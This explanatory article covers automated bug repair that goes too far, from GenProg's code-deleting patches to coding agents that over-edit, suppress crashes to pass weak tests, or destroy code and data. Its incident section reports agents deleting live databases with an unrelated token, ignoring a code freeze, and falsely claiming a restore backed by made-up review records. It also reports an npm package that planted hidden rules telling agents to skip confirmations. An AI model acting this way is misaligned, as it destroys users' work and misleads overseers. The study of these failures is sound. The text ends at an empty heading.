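# Automated bug repair that goes too far: coding agents that delete or rewrite working code, and how to keep a fix to the necessary change

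## What automated repair is and how a repair can go too far

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix bugs in other software. Researchers have built tools for it since the late 2000s. Current tools are coding agents, which are language models that can read a whole codebase, edit its files and run commands. Both older tools and coding agents can make a bug disappear by removing the feature that contained it, or bury a one-line fix in a rewrite of the surrounding code, and the usual check on their work passes in both cases. Overreach is any change in a repair beyond what the bug requires.

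### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a fault in a program's code that makes the program behave differently from what its makers intended. Take a web shop that ships orders of 50 euros or more for free and charges 5 euros for the rest. The function (a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result) that works out the charge reads:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
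        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison in the second line is wrong, because an order of exactly 50 euros has to pay. A patch is the set of lines that a repair adds, removes or alters. Programmers read it as a diff, a listing in which a minus sign marks each line that goes and a plus sign each line that comes in:

```diff
 def shipping(total):
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
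     return 5
```

Researchers use the term "oracle" for whatever determines whether the repair succeeded. It can be a human reviewer or a second program known to be correct (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*), but it is usually a test suite, a collection of small checks that each run part of the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. In security work, the oracle is often just the absence of a crash. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and passes once the bug is fixed; here it would check that `shipping(50)` returns 0. A regression test passes before the repair and should still pass afterward; here one could check that `shipping(80)` returns 0.

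Suppose the shop has only those two tests. A patch that replaces the condition `total > 50` with `True` passes both, but it makes shipping free for every order. Researchers call a patch plausible if it satisfies the oracle. This one is plausible but not correct, because a correct patch removes the fault and also preserves the rest of the intended behaviour. A third test with a 20-euro order would have caught the problem, but a finite suite checks only part of what a program should do. Wu and colleagues add that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour that the line affects.

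The survey *Program Repair* (2022) gives the example of a bug that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. A repair tool receives three tests, one of which triggers the bug, and makes all three pass by adding the condition `index<3`. The number 3 fits the tests but has nothing to do with the fault. Researchers call this failure overfitting.

To judge patches more strictly, researchers often compare them with a reference patch, a known good repair usually written by the program's own developers. A patch that differs from the reference can still be correct, because a bug can have several good repairs. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 were worded differently from the developers' versions, and some of those changed a different place in the code.

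### From search programs to coding agents

The first generation of repair tools generated candidate fixes and kept those that passed the tests. In 2012, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues described the best known of these tools, *GenProg*, which borrows its method from biological evolution. An earlier paper on this approach, *Automatic Program Repair With Evolutionary Computation*, lists what such a tool needs: the faulty source code, one failing test that shows the bug, and a few other tests that represent everything the program must still do. GenProg mutates and recombines the program's code to produce variants, scores each by the tests it passes, and continues until one passes them all. It then removes changes that aren't needed to pass the tests.

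That last step shows that the designers already cared about small patches, but it did not make the patches correct. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for 2 defects. Part of the problem was how the tests judged success. Some checked only that the program returned the normal exit code, regardless of what it had printed. Most of the patches that did produce the expected outputs amounted to deleting code.

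Qi and colleagues also point out that the test results gave the search little guidance. For most of these defects only one test failed, so the unrepaired program already scored one short of the maximum, and a variant could improve on that score only by passing every test. A competing tool that searched at random reportedly found patches faster.

A coding agent starts from a written request, typically an issue, which is a fault report or a request for a change filed with the project. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reads the issue, looks through the repository (the project's collection of files), edits files and runs commands until it has a patch or has used up its budget. The harness is the software around the model that gives it the tools to do this. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands are widely used harnesses that follow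 the pattern established by the research system SWE-agent. Agentless, another research system, instead takes the model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing the repair and validating it, with competitive results.

Agents can do much more than older repair tools, so they can overreach in more ways. GenProg recombined existing code, whereas an agent can write new code in any number of files and use the command line to delete files and change settings outside the program under repair. Agents may also work unsupervised. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) describes maintenance pipelines in which an agent investigates an incoming bug report, writes a patch and submits it with no human review.

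Much of the research on these agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the developers' fix, but doesn't see the tests. It succeeds if its patch passes both the tests that the fix made pass and a set of regression tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it did so because 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems in an audit had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and because every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the fixes or problem texts from memory.

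### Four kinds of overreach

A repair can remove a feature. The shop's patch that makes shipping free for everyone resolves the complaint about 50-euro orders, but it also removes the shipping charge for all other orders. Maintainers tend to learn of a lost feature from someone who relied on it, since a test for the feature would have blocked the patch. More seriously, Qi and colleagues found plausible patches that had deleted critical checks and so opened new security holes.

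Over-editing is fixing a fault while changing more code than the fix needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a function with an off-by-one boundary error that a one-line change corrects. The model deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, data type conversions and a procedure for resampling a curve. The one-line fix and the model's patch pass the same five tests.

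Larger changes took longer to review, and the size of a change predicted defects, in earlier research cited by *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). A long patch can also introduce a hidden regression, a fault in something that used to work and that no test covers. Goel and colleagues found that most of the unneeded code they tested in agents' patches changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs near those that the repair concerned.

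A long patch has not necessarily gone too far, though. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that agents' patches are typically wordier and more complex than developers' patches, even when they pass the tests. But Goel and colleagues found that most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified add tests and documentation, which a reviewer may well welcome.

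An agent can also repair code that works. For example, a bug may be fixed while its report stays open, and an agent that picks up the report later changes the program anyway. The right response is abstention, leaving the code as it is. Stale and repeated reports are an ordinary part of maintenance, and Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. Each needless repair risks a regression for no benefit, and over many reports the edits add up to technical debt, code that works today but makes every later change harder.

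Finally, an agent can act outside the request. In a test scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the junk along with an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The task still counts as a success, because the junk is gone. Qu and colleagues treat this as an authorisation problem, in which the agent was capable of the job but misjudged what the user had permitted. A maintainer can undo a bad edit by restoring the previous version of the code, but cannot recover a deleted file or database that nobody has backed up.

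These categories overlap, since a sprawling rewrite may also drop a feature. They differ in where a maintainer could notice the harm. A maintainer who reads the diff closely can see deletions, rewrites and needless repairs. An out-of-scope action, such as changing a database on another machine, may not appear there, because the diff lists only changes to the project's files.

### What the tests leave out

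An ordinary test suite can pass a repair that goes too far because it checks only how the repaired program behaves on the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdict as *F*<sub>U</sub>(*C*), where *U* is the test suite and *C* is the program after the repair. The verdict is 1 if *C* passes every test in *U* and 0 if it fails any. The formula includes neither the original faulty program nor the edit made to it, so a minimal fix, a complete rewrite and a program that returns hard-coded expected answers all score 1 if they pass every test. The score also gives no partial credit. In a program with four bugs, a patch that repairs three of them gets the same 0 as a patch that repairs none.

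There are two gaps here, and more testing closes only one of them. The first is that *U* contains few inputs. Adding the 20-euro order to the shop's suite exposes the patch that abolished the charge, and each further test makes a lost feature less likely to go unnoticed. The second is that the tests don't examine the edit itself. A thousand more orders would not distinguish the one-character repair of `shipping` from a 60-line replacement that returns the same charges, or reveal that the agent had emptied a folder in the meantime. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* notes that the standard evaluation scores only the final patch, and that the commands the agent ran along the way are logged but not scored.

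More tests can also do harm if they check for the wrong things. In OpenAI's audit, 35.5% of the problems had tests that accepted only one particular implementation and so failed correct repairs. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the problem description never mentioned. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three separate issues in a mathematical function, but the problem description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Such tests penalise an agent for keeping to the request, so using these scores to train or select agents favours overreach.

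A count of changed lines cannot by itself make up for what the tests miss. The patch that made shipping free for everyone changes exactly one line, as does the correct repair, and Wu and colleagues report from an early study of overfitting that making patches smaller did not solve the problem. A tight size limit would reject the 60-line rewrite but accept the free-shipping patch. The test with the 20-euro order would fail on that patch but pass on the rewrite.

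## Why deleting code can pass for a repair

### Four patches for one crash

The Python code below belongs to a shop's checkout. `RATES` lists the valid coupons, `discount` calculates how much a coupon takes off, and `total` adds up the prices and subtracts the discount if the customer entered a coupon.

```python
RATES = {"TEN": 0.1}
def discount(s, coupon):
    return s * RATES[coupon]
def total(prices, coupon):
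    s = sum(prices)
    if coupon:
        s -= discount(s, coupon)
    return s
```

An unknown coupon crashes the program, because line 3 looks up a rate that isn't in the table. The shop has three tests:

- `total([10, 20], "EXPIRED")` should return 30. This test fails, because the program crashes.
- `total([10, 20], None)`, an order without a coupon, should return 30. It passes.
- `total([], None)`, an empty basket, should return 0. It passes.

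Four different patches make all three tests pass. Patch A supplies a rate of 0 for any coupon that isn't in the table:

```diff
-    return s * RATES[coupon]
+    return s * RATES.get(coupon, 0)
```

Patch B changes line 6 so that the condition never holds:

```diff
-    if coupon:
+    if False:
```

Patch C deletes lines 1 to 3 and lines 6 and 7, which leaves only this:

```python
def total(prices, coupon):
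    s = sum(prices)
    return s
```

Patch D makes the same change as A and adds eleven lines of checks and logging.

Patch A is the repair the shop needs. With it, an expired coupon takes nothing off, and the coupon TEN still takes off 10%. Patch D also keeps the discounts but gives a reviewer much more to read. Patches B and C remove discounts, so a customer with a 30-euro basket and a valid TEN coupon pays 30 euros instead of 27.

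B and C pass the suite because only the "EXPIRED" test reaches line 7, and that test expects the full price. No test expects a discount, so any patch that stops line 7 from running will pass. One more test, with the coupon TEN, would expose both patches. A reviewer may find C harder to catch than B because `if False:` looks odd, whereas C leaves no dead code, and deleting a function and a table that nothing uses any more looks like ordinary tidying.

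B and C are code-removal patches, which only delete code or cause it to be skipped. In the projects they studied, Qi and colleagues often found the same situation as in the coupon example, where only the failing test exercises a feature and the patch removes the code it exercises.

### GenProg and the tool that could only delete

A Python version of GenProg could find a patch much like C, but never patch A. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) explains that GenProg can insert a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program, replace a statement with such a copy, or delete code. No statement in the checkout code contains `RATES.get(coupon, 0)`, so GenProg would have nothing to copy, but it could delete the `if` block in one step.

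Qi and colleagues examined the published patches of GenProg and two successors, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which tries to detect equivalent candidate patches). For each plausible patch, they checked whether it had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`. The RSRepair figures below cover 24 defects and the others cover 105.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | Correct | Defects with a correct patch |
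|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 3 |

Many of the patches looked more complicated than a deletion, and AE's checks for equivalent patches did not show how many of them had the same effect as one.

Most of the patches in the second column did not properly pass their own tests. For example, the test script for PHP, a programming language, is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script with the patched version of PHP. If a patch damaged PHP so badly that the script crashed, the harness could record the crash as a success. GenProg's developers had published 196 patches for PHP defects, and only 29 of them were plausible.

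Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the fault and works through the top 500. It first tries forcing each `if` condition to be always true or always false (as in Patch B), then inserting a `return` before a statement, and finally deleting statements.

Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and AE for 27, so the earlier tools' more elaborate methods gave them almost no advantage on these defects. The test suites were also weak enough to accept a program with functionality removed for about a quarter of the defects.

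The three correct patches show that removal can be the right repair. One fixed `substr_compare`, a PHP function that compares parts of two strings. The developers deleted an `if` statement, and Kali's patch had the same effect because it added a condition that could never be true.

Some of the incorrect patches left programs unable to do their ordinary work. A patched gzip, for instance, could not decompress normal files. Others removed safety checks. The image library libtiff had a check against integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the computer to store correctly) that sometimes rejected valid input. One test triggered this error, but no test contained an input that the check should reject. The patches deleted the check, which brought back a vulnerability from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run code of their choice.

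Not every incorrect deletion made things worse. The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches let it start by removing the check. Other patches stopped crashes by preventing the program from releasing memory. The program then uses more and more memory, but it may exit before running out. Qi and colleagues note that human developers use the same workaround for difficult memory bugs.

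Deletion patches can also look good to people who read them. In an earlier study, developers answered maintenance questions about code with GenProg patches as accurately as they did about code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the GenProg patches amounted to a deletion. They also note that the study does not indicate whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong.

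Better tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches. A likely reason is that it could not generate the correct ones. A later tool, SPR, has a search space that contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those 20 patches are in GenProg's search space.

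Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun also addressed the problem in 2015 in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, a paper on overfitting. Patches B and C overfit the shop's three tests. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) cite that paper in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* as one of the precedents for the problems they found in evaluating patches from current models.

GenProg's results came from C programs and a set of defects that its own developers had assembled. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, rebuilt GenProg and Kali for Java and ran them on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection by other researchers. The Java version of GenProg found plausible patches for 27 bugs, and the Java version of Kali, jKali, found them for 22. Together with a third tool, Nopol, which repairs or adds conditions, they produced 84 patches for 47 bugs.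 Martinez and colleagues read every patch and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They lacked the subject knowledge to judge the other 12.

They used jKali mainly to detect bugs they call under-specified. If deleting code makes a failing test pass, the deleted code probably did something that no test checks. On this view, a successful deletion is a sign of a gap in the test suite, whatever the merits of the patch.

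### Code removal on real build failures

Collections of bugs for repair research are selected and cleaned, so they may not show how often deleting code would satisfy the tests of an ordinary project. Ginelli and colleagues instead studied failures from continuous integration, a service many projects use to build the program and run its tests whenever somebody submits a change. A bot called Repairnator had recorded 14,132 failed builds from Java projects between February 2017 and September 2018. The researchers kept those in which exactly one test had failed or crashed, then reran them in March 2020 to check that the failure still occurred, which left 1,918 builds.

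Ginelli and colleagues ran jKali on each build for up to 100 minutes to look for every possible removal patch, and it found at least one for 52 builds, or 2.7%. Earlier experiments with Kali and its Java versions had found patches for between 9% and 36% of the bugs. The researchers suspect that those experiments overestimated how common such patches are, because their bug collections were small and selected.

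The 2.7% figure is encouraging for ordinary test suites, but it only measures how often a tool can get the tests to pass with a single removal. A coding agent can delete several pieces of code at once and adjust the rest to fit, as patch C does, and the study doesn't show how often an agent would do that.

Ginelli and colleagues then worked out why the tests had accepted each removal. They counted a patch as correct only if it was identical to the developers' change or behaved the same way.

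| Why the removal passed | Builds |
|---|---|
| The tests did not check the removed behaviour | 24 |
| The failing test was flaky: it fails on some runs and passes on others | 11 |
| The failing test was itself wrong | 9 |
| The removal caused the test to skip its own check | 6 |
| The removal was correct | 2 |

The largest group works like the coupon example. In one build, a test sent a request to a web server and checked the status code of the reply. jKali deleted the line that attached the headers (the part of a request that describes it to the server), and the reply then had the expected status code. No test checked the headers, and jKali found six ways to leave them out.

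When a test is flaky, the patch usually has nothing to do with why it passes. Some of these patches only changed what the program logged, and the test happened to pass on the next run. Ginelli and colleagues suggest running the failing test several times before accepting any patch.

A wrong test can push a repair tool into damaging correct code. One test expected a vehicle report to give a speed of 10 when the right value was 0. The developers later corrected the test, but the repair tool jKali deleted the line `return false` from the code that compares two reports, so any two reports counted as equal and the test passed.

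Ginelli and colleagues use the term "rottening test" for a test whose checks run only under some condition. One such test checked a record's priority if the record had one, and crashed during the check. jKali deleted the line that stores the priority. The test then skipped the check and passed, although the program no longer stored priorities.

Removing code was the right fix in two builds. In the first, a contributor to the project pac4j had proposed a change that overrode an existing method, and the build failed. jKali made the new method always return an empty value, so the program behaved as if the method weren't there. The maintainers had the same effect by rejecting the proposed change. In the second, jKali and the developer deleted the same assignment to a variable. But jKali also found another patch for that build, which got rid of the error by deleting the instruction that saves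 the data to the database, and both patches passed the tests.

The developers themselves removed code in 6 of the 52 builds. Three of those fixes reverted an earlier change, two deleted an assignment and one deleted an annotation (a label attached to a piece of code). This suggests that removal is more likely to be the right fix when a recent addition caused the fault, though six cases are too few to be sure. The developers' most common response, in 19 builds, was to correct the tests or their data and leave the program unchanged.

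Researchers disagree somewhat about whether an incorrect removal is a useful clue. Qi and colleagues found that Kali's patches often pointed to the exact lines that needed changing, and recommended using them for debugging. The patches for the build failures were less accurate about location. In 8 of the 14 builds where the developers had changed the program itself, jKali's patch was in an entirely different place. Ginelli and colleagues still consider the patches informative, but more as evidence of what the tests leave unchecked than as a guide to where the bug is.

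### When the oracle is only the absence of a crash

Language models can write patch A, which removes one of the causes of GenProg's deletions. The oracle is still weak, and it is weakest for crashes and security vulnerabilities, where a patch often passes if the program no longer crashes.

This oracle is even weaker than the shop's first test, which required a total of 30. If the only requirement were that `total([10, 20], "EXPIRED")` not crash, a patch that made every order with a coupon free would also be plausible. It would pass the shop's two other tests, since neither uses a coupon.

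Le and colleagues measured how much this matters for current models, using 112 past security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with a proof of concept (an input or short program that triggers it) and the project's existing tests. They also collected the tests that developers had added when fixing the bug, which check how the program should behave on inputs close to the one that triggered it. An agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, and wrote a patch without seeing the added tests.

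| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' added tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Even with the newest of the three models, about one in three patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. The newer models did better on both measures, but Opus 4.7 would appear to have nearly solved the task if judged only by whether the crash stopped. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they were little help in identifying the bad ones.

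One of the bugs, in PHP's `range` function, gives a possible example of such a failure. The function produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second endpoint is an empty list, crashed because PHP mistook the inputs for text. The developers corrected the condition that caused this mistake. A more defensive patch leaves that condition unchanged, checks the inputs just before the crash would happen, and reports an error unless both are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

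But PHP deliberately allows a number to be combined with a number written as text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. The developers' patch preserves this feature, while the defensive patch removes it by adding code that rejects such calls. Because the defensive patch only adds lines, checking the diff for deletions would not reveal the loss.

Le and colleagues do not count how many of the failing patches disabled a feature in this way, and some may have failed only because the developers' tests were too narrow. The figures of 33% to 44% therefore show how often a crash-only oracle accepts a patch that a stricter one rejects, not how often models delete features.

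A patch that only suppresses a crash can still help users by keeping a server running, as with lighttpd. But Le and colleagues argue that a patch is strictly worse than none if it stops the known input from triggering the failure and breaks part of a feature, because it hides the underlying vulnerability and leads people to believe the problem is gone. Their argument is strongest for security bugs, where an attacker can look for another input that reaches the same fault.

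The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a harder setting. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 534 kernel crashes found by Syzkaller, a program that searches for crashes by trying large numbers of generated inputs. Such a crash typically comes with an automatic report and a single input that reproduces it, but no written description of what the affected code was supposed to do. Huang and colleagues ran the input 25 times on the patched kernel and counted the crash as resolved if it did not recur.

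Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74% of the crashes, and its patch was equivalent to the developers' patch for 20%. Two patches counted as equivalent only if they had the same structure and logic, apart from variable names. Another language model compared them, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on about 90% of 79 patches from an earlier study. Since a good repair can differ from the developers' version, Huang and colleagues treat 20% as a lower bound on the share of valid patches and 74% as an upper bound. It is therefore unclear whether most of the patches that resolved a crash were valid.

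They describe three common patterns among the patches that stopped the crash without matching the developers' repair, but give no figures for how often each occurred:

- The patch returns early or otherwise steers around the failing code. They call this amputation, and it is what patch B does to the coupons.
- The patch replaces a bad value with an acceptable one where the program should have reported an error.
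- The patch stops the crash but leaves other parts of the program's state, or its handling of errors, inconsistent with the change.

The second pattern resembles patch A, which also replaces a missing value with a harmless one. Patch A is correct because, under the shop's first test, an expired coupon should leave the price at 30. If the shop had wanted to tell the customer that the coupon was invalid, the same line of code would have hidden the error. Neither the code alone nor a report that contains only a crash is enough to determine whether the patch fixes the error or hides it.

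Letting an agent check its work against a weak oracle mostly improves its score on that oracle. Huang and colleagues gave an agent running Gemini 3 Pro a command that built the modified kernel and reported whether the crash still occurred. The share of crashes it resolved rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' stayed at about 15%, rising by only a quarter of a percentage point. Without the command, about a quarter of the crash-stopping patches had matched the developers' repair. If the additional patches had been equally good, the share of equivalent patches should have risen by about four points. The additional bugs may have been harder, or had more than one good repair, but Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the gain came from suppressing crashes.

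Le and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. For the 62 bugs in Go, they compared runs with and without access to the short program that triggers the bug. With the program, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' added tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

When Huang and colleagues told the agent which files the developers had changed, it resolved 69% of crashes instead of 75%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' rose from 15% to 17%. They interpret this as the agent suppressing crashes less often.

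## Reported cases of agents deleting code and data

Experiments on collected bugs show what agents do under test conditions, but evidence from ordinary use comes mainly from developers who posted about their losses and journalists who reported them. In some cases an agent removed source code while making a fix. In others it destroyed data or infrastructure (the servers, networks and databases that a program runs on). Editor defects have also made files disappear, but those losses are not evidence about the model's judgement.

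### Source code removed during a fix

The most widely reported case of an agent deleting source code comes from a developer's Reddit post in May 2026. The developer said they had asked a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 to close some gaps in a live web portal's authentication (the code that checks who a user is). According to *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines* (Bondarev, 2026), the job required changing about 70 lines across eight functions in three files. The agent opened a pull request (a set of changes proposed for review) that touched 340 files. It added about 400 lines and deleted 28,745, including files from an unrelated e-commerce template.

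A second change caused the outage. The agent edited a routing setting, which sent visitors' requests to a service that did not exist, and the portal returned "not found" errors for 33 minutes, until the developer restored the earlier version by hand. The agent then reported that it had restored the portal itself, citing a recovery build that the developer had cancelled. The developer also found that the agent had made up records of consultations and a post-mortem in the repository, which made the changes look reviewed and approved.

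The developer later blamed a package from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The package imitated the branding of Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, and had placed hidden rules for agents in the repository. The rules required the agent to skip confirmation prompts, release every successful build automatically, retry failed releases and rewrite its own rule files. Some were in Vietnamese, with trigger phrases in Turkish.

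it-daily's *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* treats the package as the established root cause and clears the model. That goes further than the evidence. The reported rules would explain why the agent released its changes without asking anyone, but none of them called for deleting unrelated code. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* adds that Google had not independently verified the incident.

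The retellings also differ on what the task was. it-daily describes a large-scale refactoring (reorganising existing code), in which heavy deletion would be much less surprising than in a 70-line authentication fix. Without the pull request, it is hard to tell how many of the 28,745 lines the portal was using. Neither Bondarev nor it-daily names a feature that users lost to the deletion.

Complaints on Google's developer forum are even harder to assess. In *Critical Bug Report*, an Antigravity user writes that the editor removes working code even after the instruction "no deleting code". A follow-up claims that the editor wiped the entire project with both models the user tried. The user supplies no log or commit (a saved version in the project's history). The complaint includes a sentence about what will happen "once you drop that into the thread", which suggests that a chatbot drafted at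 least part of it. The user blames a faulty "internal cleanup protocol" without evidence that one exists, so the cause could be the model or the editor.

Another thread, *Antigravity deleted 1900 lines of code before committed to git*, concerns code that the user had not yet committed, so no one can use the project's history to confirm what the agent removed.

Few of the publicised cases are well-documented deletions of source code. Projects' issue trackers and commit histories may contain better examples, because a commit records exactly which lines an agent deleted.

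### Data and infrastructure destroyed during a fix

The losses of data are better documented, partly because the companies involved have replied in public. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the sequence, mostly from Crane's own posts:

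1. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the software, and ran into a problem with a credential (a password or key that one system uses to access another).
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting stored data at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. To do so it used an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file.
4. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
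5. The storage was tied to the live database, and the same command erased the backups, which Railway kept close to it.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car. Crane began rebuilding the data from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data and keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own.

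Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. He blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, rather than the agent or Railway alone. The sequence of events supports his view, since a confirmation prompt or a token with narrower permissions could have stopped the deletion regardless of what the agent tried to do.

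Amazon disputes most of a Financial Times report linking its coding agent, Kiro, to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* and PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* summarise the report. Amazon responded in a blog post, and a spokesperson gave further details in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*.

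| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without intervention, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
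| Responsibility | Amazon's AI tools played a part | User error, which could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand |

The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

Amazon's account of the December outage and that of the newspaper's sources can both be right, because Amazon mostly explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the sources describe what Kiro did. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show whether an engineer asked to resolve the issue would have chosen to.

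According to The Decoder, Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem of the outage, which would be better evidence than either side's statements. But internal documents can change too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a document about later outages of Amazon's website and app that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Amazon says publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

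Nolan's main case is that of the engineer Alexey Grigorev. He was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when he noticed that the agent was destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. The agent should only have cleaned up duplicates, but a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He took much of the blame himself, writing that he had let the agent both make and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have caught the mistake.

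In this case the agent was mistaken about what was real. Better judgement about the task's scope might not have been enough, because removing duplicates was part of the job.

The earliest of these cases, from July 2025, is less clearly a repair. Jason Lemkin had spent several days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, and the project's instruction file contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran a command that emptied the live database. Hackaday reproduces the agent's messages to Lemkin but mentions no bug that the agent was trying to fix.

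Lemkin eventually recovered the data, according to the AI Incident Database, although Hackaday had reported that Replit had no way to undo the deletion and that he had lost everything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and did not dispute the agent's role. He said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an app could not reach the data of the app's users.

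More recent reports are less detailed. In July 2026 Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, wrote that GPT-5.6 had deleted his entire live database and that no other model had done this to him. *Developers Claim OpenAI's New AI Model is Going Rogue and Deleting Files* (Wright, 2026) says that several other people reported deletions by the same model. Lemos's comparison with earlier models is one person's experience, and an increase in complaints soon after a release could also reflect a surge in use. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

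### Files lost through a defect in the editor

Bugs in the software that coding agents use to edit files can delete code. In *Source file deleted*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a source file vanished while the agent was running Gemini 3. The user had sent another message without accepting or rejecting the agent's last change. A member of Cursor's staff called the deletion "definitely a bug" in how the editor handles messages sent while changes are pending. The user recovered the file from a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the project.

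The diagnosis is plausible but not certain. The user first described sending a clarification while the change was pending, and later denied having sent one after the agent's message appeared. Another user in the thread had told a model to remove a fix and do it differently, and the whole file disappeared. The same defect could have caused this, or the model could have taken "remove that" to mean the file.

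The thread also contains a smaller but clearer example of overreach. The user asked the agent which of two game designs it would recommend, and the agent built one of them without being asked.

In the case described in a second thread, *Agents are deleting files while editing*, a build failed, the agent kept editing, and files became empty or disappeared. The staff member who replied thought it looked like the known bug and asked for the request identifiers to check. The thread could otherwise easily be read as a case of an agent deleting code to clear a build failure.

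Other apparent losses involve no decision by a model. In May 2026 an automatic update replaced the Antigravity editor with a new application that looked for its data in a different folder. SoylentNews reports that users' chat histories and settings seemed to have vanished, although the files were still on their computers. Users who notice only that their data is missing can easily blame the agent.

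### Why case reports cannot give a rate

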